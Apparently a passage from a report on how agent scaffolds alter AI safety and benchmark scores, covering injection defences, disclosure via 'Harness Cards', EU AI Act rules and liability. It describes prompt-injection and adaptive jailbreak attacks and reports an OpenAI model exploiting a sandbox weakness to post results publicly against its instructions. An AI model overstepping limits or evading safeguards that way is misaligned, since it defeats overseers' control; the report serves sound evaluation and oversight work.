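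The right rules also depend on the agent's task. A finance agent needs a record of past transactions, because selling an asset and paying an outside account may each be acceptable but together can empty the client's account. A file-management agent instead needs checks on what each command would do.

All 15 scaffolds compared the agent's proposed action with what the user had asked for. Only two, both for Sonnet, also scanned incoming content for injected instructions. The scanner is a copy of the agent's own model, so a model that follows an injected instruction will probably also fail to flag it. In one test, outside text turned a request to buy shares into an order to sell them. The scaffold never detected the text, but it blocked the sale because the user had asked to buy. Checking actions is a better basis for control than readable text alone, because an attacker can reword an instruction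 endlessly but still needs the agent to do something harmful.

Adding rules didn't always make a system safer. For a telecoms agent using Kimi K2.5, the search deleted a general safety policy because the policy stopped no attack that the specific checks missed, and it had reduced the share of harmless tasks the agent completed by 10 percentage points.

But the search didn't always find a good balance. With DeepSeek V4-Flash managing files, 26 of 35 direct attacks still succeeded, compared with 33 without a defence. With Progent, only one attack succeeded, but the agent completed 9 of 30 harmless tasks instead of 24.

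## What should be tested and disclosed

A defence that works well with one model may work badly with another, so a safety score means little unless the tester specifies whether it covers the bare model, one configuration, or all the scaffolds that people might build around the model.

### The model, the configuration or every possible scaffold

In the chemistry tests by Lee and colleagues, plainly worded harmful requests to GPT-5.2 succeeded 2% of the time in STELLA but 72% in DrugAgent, the least safe of the five scaffolds. If laboratories used all five equally often, the average success rate would be about 24%.

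The case for judging the model itself is that the same weights go into many products, so one good test helps everyone who builds on them. Also, only the developer can fix a fault in the weights. A bare-model score is a fair basis for comparing models, but it's a poor guide to typical use now that so much use happens inside scaffolds. Testing the model in a few common scaffolds gives a better estimate.

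A hospital that wants to give an agent access to patient records needs to know how often that agent fails with its own directives, skills and permissions. Only a test of the exact configuration can show this. The result may not apply to another hospital's agent, and it goes out of date when anyone changes a layer.

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to consider the whole range of scaffolds, because a malicious user will pick whichever one works. This range has no clear limit, but testers can set one by specifying a level of effort, such as what a skilled team could build in three months. The results will still depend on how good the testers are.

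### Disclosing the scaffold with every score

Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the software repair tasks in SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. Six leading models were within 4.9 points of each other in the standard scaffold, so comparing one company's score from its own product with another's from the standard scaffold could easily rank the two models wrongly. Comparisons that use the same scaffold have been rare. Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier researchers had tested at least four of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's models with the same scaffold on only two of its nine benchmarks.

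Zhang and colleagues, who give the SWE-bench Pro figures in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, propose that every agent score come with a "Harness Card" with seven headings.

| Heading | What the tester records |
|---|---|
| Execution | Where the agent runs, its sandbox, and its limits on steps and tasks |
| Tool | The tools, their input formats and how they report errors |
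| Context | The window limit, the rules for shortening and retrieving text, and any lasting memory |
| Scheduling | The control loop and its rules for retrying or escalating |
| Observability | Logs and other records of the run |
| Verification | Checks on the output and detection of anomalies |
| Governance | Permissions, limits on side effects, and points where a person must approve |

To compare models, they recommend either using one scaffold for all of them or varying both model and scaffold, with at least two of each. In part of their own experiment, GPT-5.4 solved 55.0% of tasks in a minimal scaffold and 63.5% in a full one, while GLM-5.1 solved 52.5% and 65.5%. The full scaffold added 10.75 percentage points on average, whereas the two models' averages differed by only 0.25. Each score comes from only 200 attempts, so GPT-5.4's lead of 2.5 points in the minimal scaffold and GLM-5.1's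 lead of 2 in the full one could easily be chance, and the results don't establish which model is better in either scaffold.

A simpler rule would be for everyone to use the same scaffold, and Epoch AI recommends mini-SWE-agent for comparing models. Zhang and colleagues accept this as valid, but point out that any standard scaffold will suit some models better than others. Even with disclosure, a company could try ten scaffolds, publish the best score and fill in the card honestly, a problem Zhang and colleagues leave open. Reporting how many scaffolds the company tried would help, though outsiders would find that number hard to check.

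A safety score should also come with the exact text of directives and skills, since a single line can change what an agent does. It should be reported alongside the bare model's score, as Lee and colleagues recommend. Their adaptive attack, which rewords a request in response to the model's earlier answers, succeeded on 58% of requests with GPT-5.2 in DrugAgent and 60% with GPT-5.5 in CACTUS. On the bare models, it succeeded on 56% of requests with GPT-5.2 but only 2% with GPT-5.5. A laboratory using GPT-5.2 in DrugAgent would therefore need a safer model, while one using GPT-5.5 in CACTUS would do better to change the scaffold.

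### Computing resources also change the score

Two testers using the same model and scaffold can get different scores because their computers differ. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment that ran the same Claude model, scaffold and Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks under six resource settings. The strictest setting stopped a task as soon as it used more than the benchmark's recommended resources, and the loosest had no limit. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting, and the share of tasks that failed because of infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%.

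Fewer crashes explain only part of the gain. Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount cut errors to 2.1% but made no clear difference to the score, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut errors by another 1.6 points and raised the score by almost 4 points, so more than half of that rise must have another cause. Anthropic's explanation is that agents could now use methods that need more resources. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large collection of Python packages, which under a tight limit uses up the memory before they have written any of the solution. Other models avoid this by writing the mathematics from scratch.

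The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the resources guaranteed to each task and the limit at which the task is stopped. It also advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points until testers have documented and matched their set-ups. In tests for dangerous abilities, the main risk is that a tight limit could make a model look less capable than it would be on an attacker's better hardware.

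### Estimating the worst case

To predict a model's typical performance, Gundlach and colleagues recommend testing it in the scaffold people will use. To estimate its maximum ability, they recommend testing it in several scaffolds and taking the best result.

Taking the best result from several scaffolds can overstate what a model can do. Suppose three scaffolds each have a 50% chance of passing each of 100 tasks. If their results vary independently, the highest of the three scores will average about 54%. Testers can correct for this by choosing the best scaffold on one set of tasks and measuring it on another.

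The best single score can also understate the danger, because an attacker can switch scaffolds between tasks. If two scaffolds each solve 40 of 100 tasks and 20 of those are the same, the best single score is 40%, but together they solve 60%. Testers should report both the best single score and the combined score, along with the number of attempts, since extra attempts raise the combined score even if the scaffolds are identical. Neither score accounts for better scaffolds built later.

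### When to test again

Lee and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests whenever the model, system instructions, tools or control loop change. Repeating every test each time is impractical for a product with several releases a week, since even a modest test of combinations can take thousands of runs. A more realistic policy would be to run a short, fixed set of tests after every change and a full set at regular intervals and after major changes.

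The size of a change does not reliably predict its effect. Anthropic's limits on the length of Claude Code's messages looked minor but made the code it wrote worse. The short test should therefore always cover refusals, forbidden actions and quality of work, whatever the change was meant to affect.

A company may not know that its agent has changed. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without notice while keeping the same address for calling it. Services that resell access to models can also supply differently compressed versions under one name. Regular tests are a partial defence, but providers should also announce such changes.

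### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the systems that companies build with them. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that on 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for models. Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code, but Meta has not.

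The Code's safety chapter, reproduced in full in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to the most advanced models. Developers must use state-of-the-art elicitation, and their tests must "match the expected use context (e.g. equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access)". The expected context is based on products planned or considered for the model, and on products the developer knows people use with similar models. This rule is sensible for existing kinds of scaffold, but it doesn't cover new kinds that outsiders invent after release.

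Other parts of the chapter partly fill this gap. Developers must be able to elicit the model's capabilities as well as the people likely to misuse it can, and their safety margins must allow for improvements in capability after the assessment. They must also monitor the model after release, and update their report to the AI Office if a material change in the model's tools or integrations undermines their case that the risks are acceptable.

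The Code doesn't specify how large the safety margin should be, which changes are material or how much effort a tester should assume an outsider will make. It is more precise about theft, where it describes non-state attackers as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Similar figures for elicitation would make the requirement much easier to check. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, but outsiders can keep improving their scaffolds for as long as the model is available.

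The Code also does little for public disclosure. Developers report to the AI Office how they elicited the model's abilities, and on request they must describe, as far as they know, how the model fits into AI systems. The public gets a summary at most, so the Code won't give outside readers anything like a Harness Card.

The chapter deliberately covers models "and not AI systems", which is its largest omission. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model therefore has no duties under it. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, a guide for developers, stresses that the model provider's compliance work does not cover that company's agent. The European Commission says the Act's rules for AI systems apply to agents, but the rules for high-risk systems won't take effect until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Until then,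 a company can put a thoroughly tested model into a scaffold that has had far less scrutiny.

### What companies have committed to

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early survey of three companies' policies, found that the policies included tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities. A sample policy published by METR (2025) requires state-of-the-art techniques for this elicitation. Such wording leaves the choice of scaffold to companies, so the reports they publish about each model matter more.

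The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight companies reported with the Code's requirement. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it lists flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and results from five attempts per task in some weapons-related tests. These details help a reader judge how hard the testers tried, but they don't describe the scaffold. The comparison is more than a year old, so companies may report more now.

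OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the most informative company account, describes failures during internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then used it to submit the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them, so it had seemed adequate until the model changed. This is a strong argument for retesting a scaffold whenever the model inside it changes.

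OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed this behaviour. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can stop it. When it recreated some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It concludes that test conditions "will never perfectly match" actual use, so developers also need monitoring and the ability to withdraw a model.

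That approach worked because OpenAI controlled the model, the scaffold and everyone's access. The account contains no plan for scaffolds that customers build. A customer who calls the model from a different control loop wouldn't automatically have the monitor, and no company can pause a model whose weights people have downloaded.

### Who answers for a failure

Suppose a company installs a free skill for processing invoices. The skill contains the line "Pay invoices under €5,000 without asking", which its author wrote for a firm where someone had already approved every invoice. The company has given its agent access to a bank account, and a criminal sends a false invoice for €4,900. The agent pays it, and each party apart from the criminal can plausibly blame another.

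| Party | What it could have done | What it probably didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to question unusual payments | Which skills and permissions the agent had |
| Scaffold developer | Require approval for payments | That nobody had checked the invoices |
| Skill author | State that the skill assumes earlier approval | Who would install the skill |
| Company using the agent | Test the full configuration and limit payments | How the skill's author expected people to use it |

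The company using the agent should be mainly responsible for testing it, because only that company has the complete configuration. This would be unfair if model developers and skill authors could withhold relevant facts, so developers should announce new versions, and authors should state what permissions and safeguards their skills assume. Authors are often hard to hold responsible, since anyone can publish a skill under a new name. The marketplaces that distribute skills are easier to find and could check them before publication.

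Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that in the EU, the AI Office supervises models and any AI system whose provider also made the model. National authorities supervise most other systems. If Anthropic's model fails in Claude Code, the AI Office is responsible for supervising both, but if it fails in another company's agent, the AI Office and a national authority may have to work out whether the model or the agent was at fault. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* says that companies building on a model can now report suspected violations by its provider. According to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025), the Commission also planned guidance on how responsibility is divided among the companies involved.

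According to the website Agent Liability EU, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets a victim recover compensation from any one of several parties that contributed to the same damage. The victim doesn't have to work out how each layer contributed, but the parties still have to divide the cost among themselves.

They can do that only if they can find the cause. Anthropic needed more than a week to confirm a bug in Claude Code even though it controlled both the product and the model. When four parties own the layers, perhaps none of them can remove one layer at a time and rerun the agent. The company using the agent should therefore record, for each run, the version of every layer and the text the agent loaded. The Code requires model developers to analyse the causes of serious incidents, and acknowledges that the relevant information is often dispersed and may be lost. But it can't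 require a company that only uses the model to keep those records.

### Whether scaffolds need protection from theft

In March 2026, the source code of Claude Code leaked by accident. Gundlach and colleagues use this case to argue that protecting scaffolds may be as important as protecting model weights. Stealing either one is of limited use if the scaffold and model work well only together, but a leaked scaffold that works with any model could improve many models at once.

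Evidence is mixed on how much a leaked scaffold helps rivals. The scaffold that Lin and colleagues evolved for GPT-5.4 also helped models from three other families. But Claude Code had no significant lead over the free mini-SWE-agent, so its leak probably gave rivals little extra ability in ordinary coding. A private scaffold optimised for finding security flaws could be much more dangerous if attackers obtained it.

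A leak also reveals how a product's permission checks work, which helps attackers look for gaps. This is a weaker reason for secrecy, because a check that fails once people understand it was never very safe, and agents such as OpenCode publish their code. The Claude Code leak had some public benefit, since *Harness Engineering* used it to describe how the product works.

The Code's detailed rules against theft cover model parameters and don't mention scaffold code. General measures such as access controls would protect both. As a further precaution, Gundlach and colleagues suggest making a valuable scaffold depend on tools that work only inside the company, so that a stolen copy is of little use.

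Developers can disclose scaffolds and still protect them from theft. A Harness Card describes a scaffold without including its source code, which is enough for most readers of a benchmark. If a scaffold is built to bring out a dangerous ability, the developer could publish the score and a general description, and give the source code only to regulators and outside evaluators who can keep it secure. The Code already lists securely releasing elicitation techniques to the AI Office as one way to show that others can reproduce a result.
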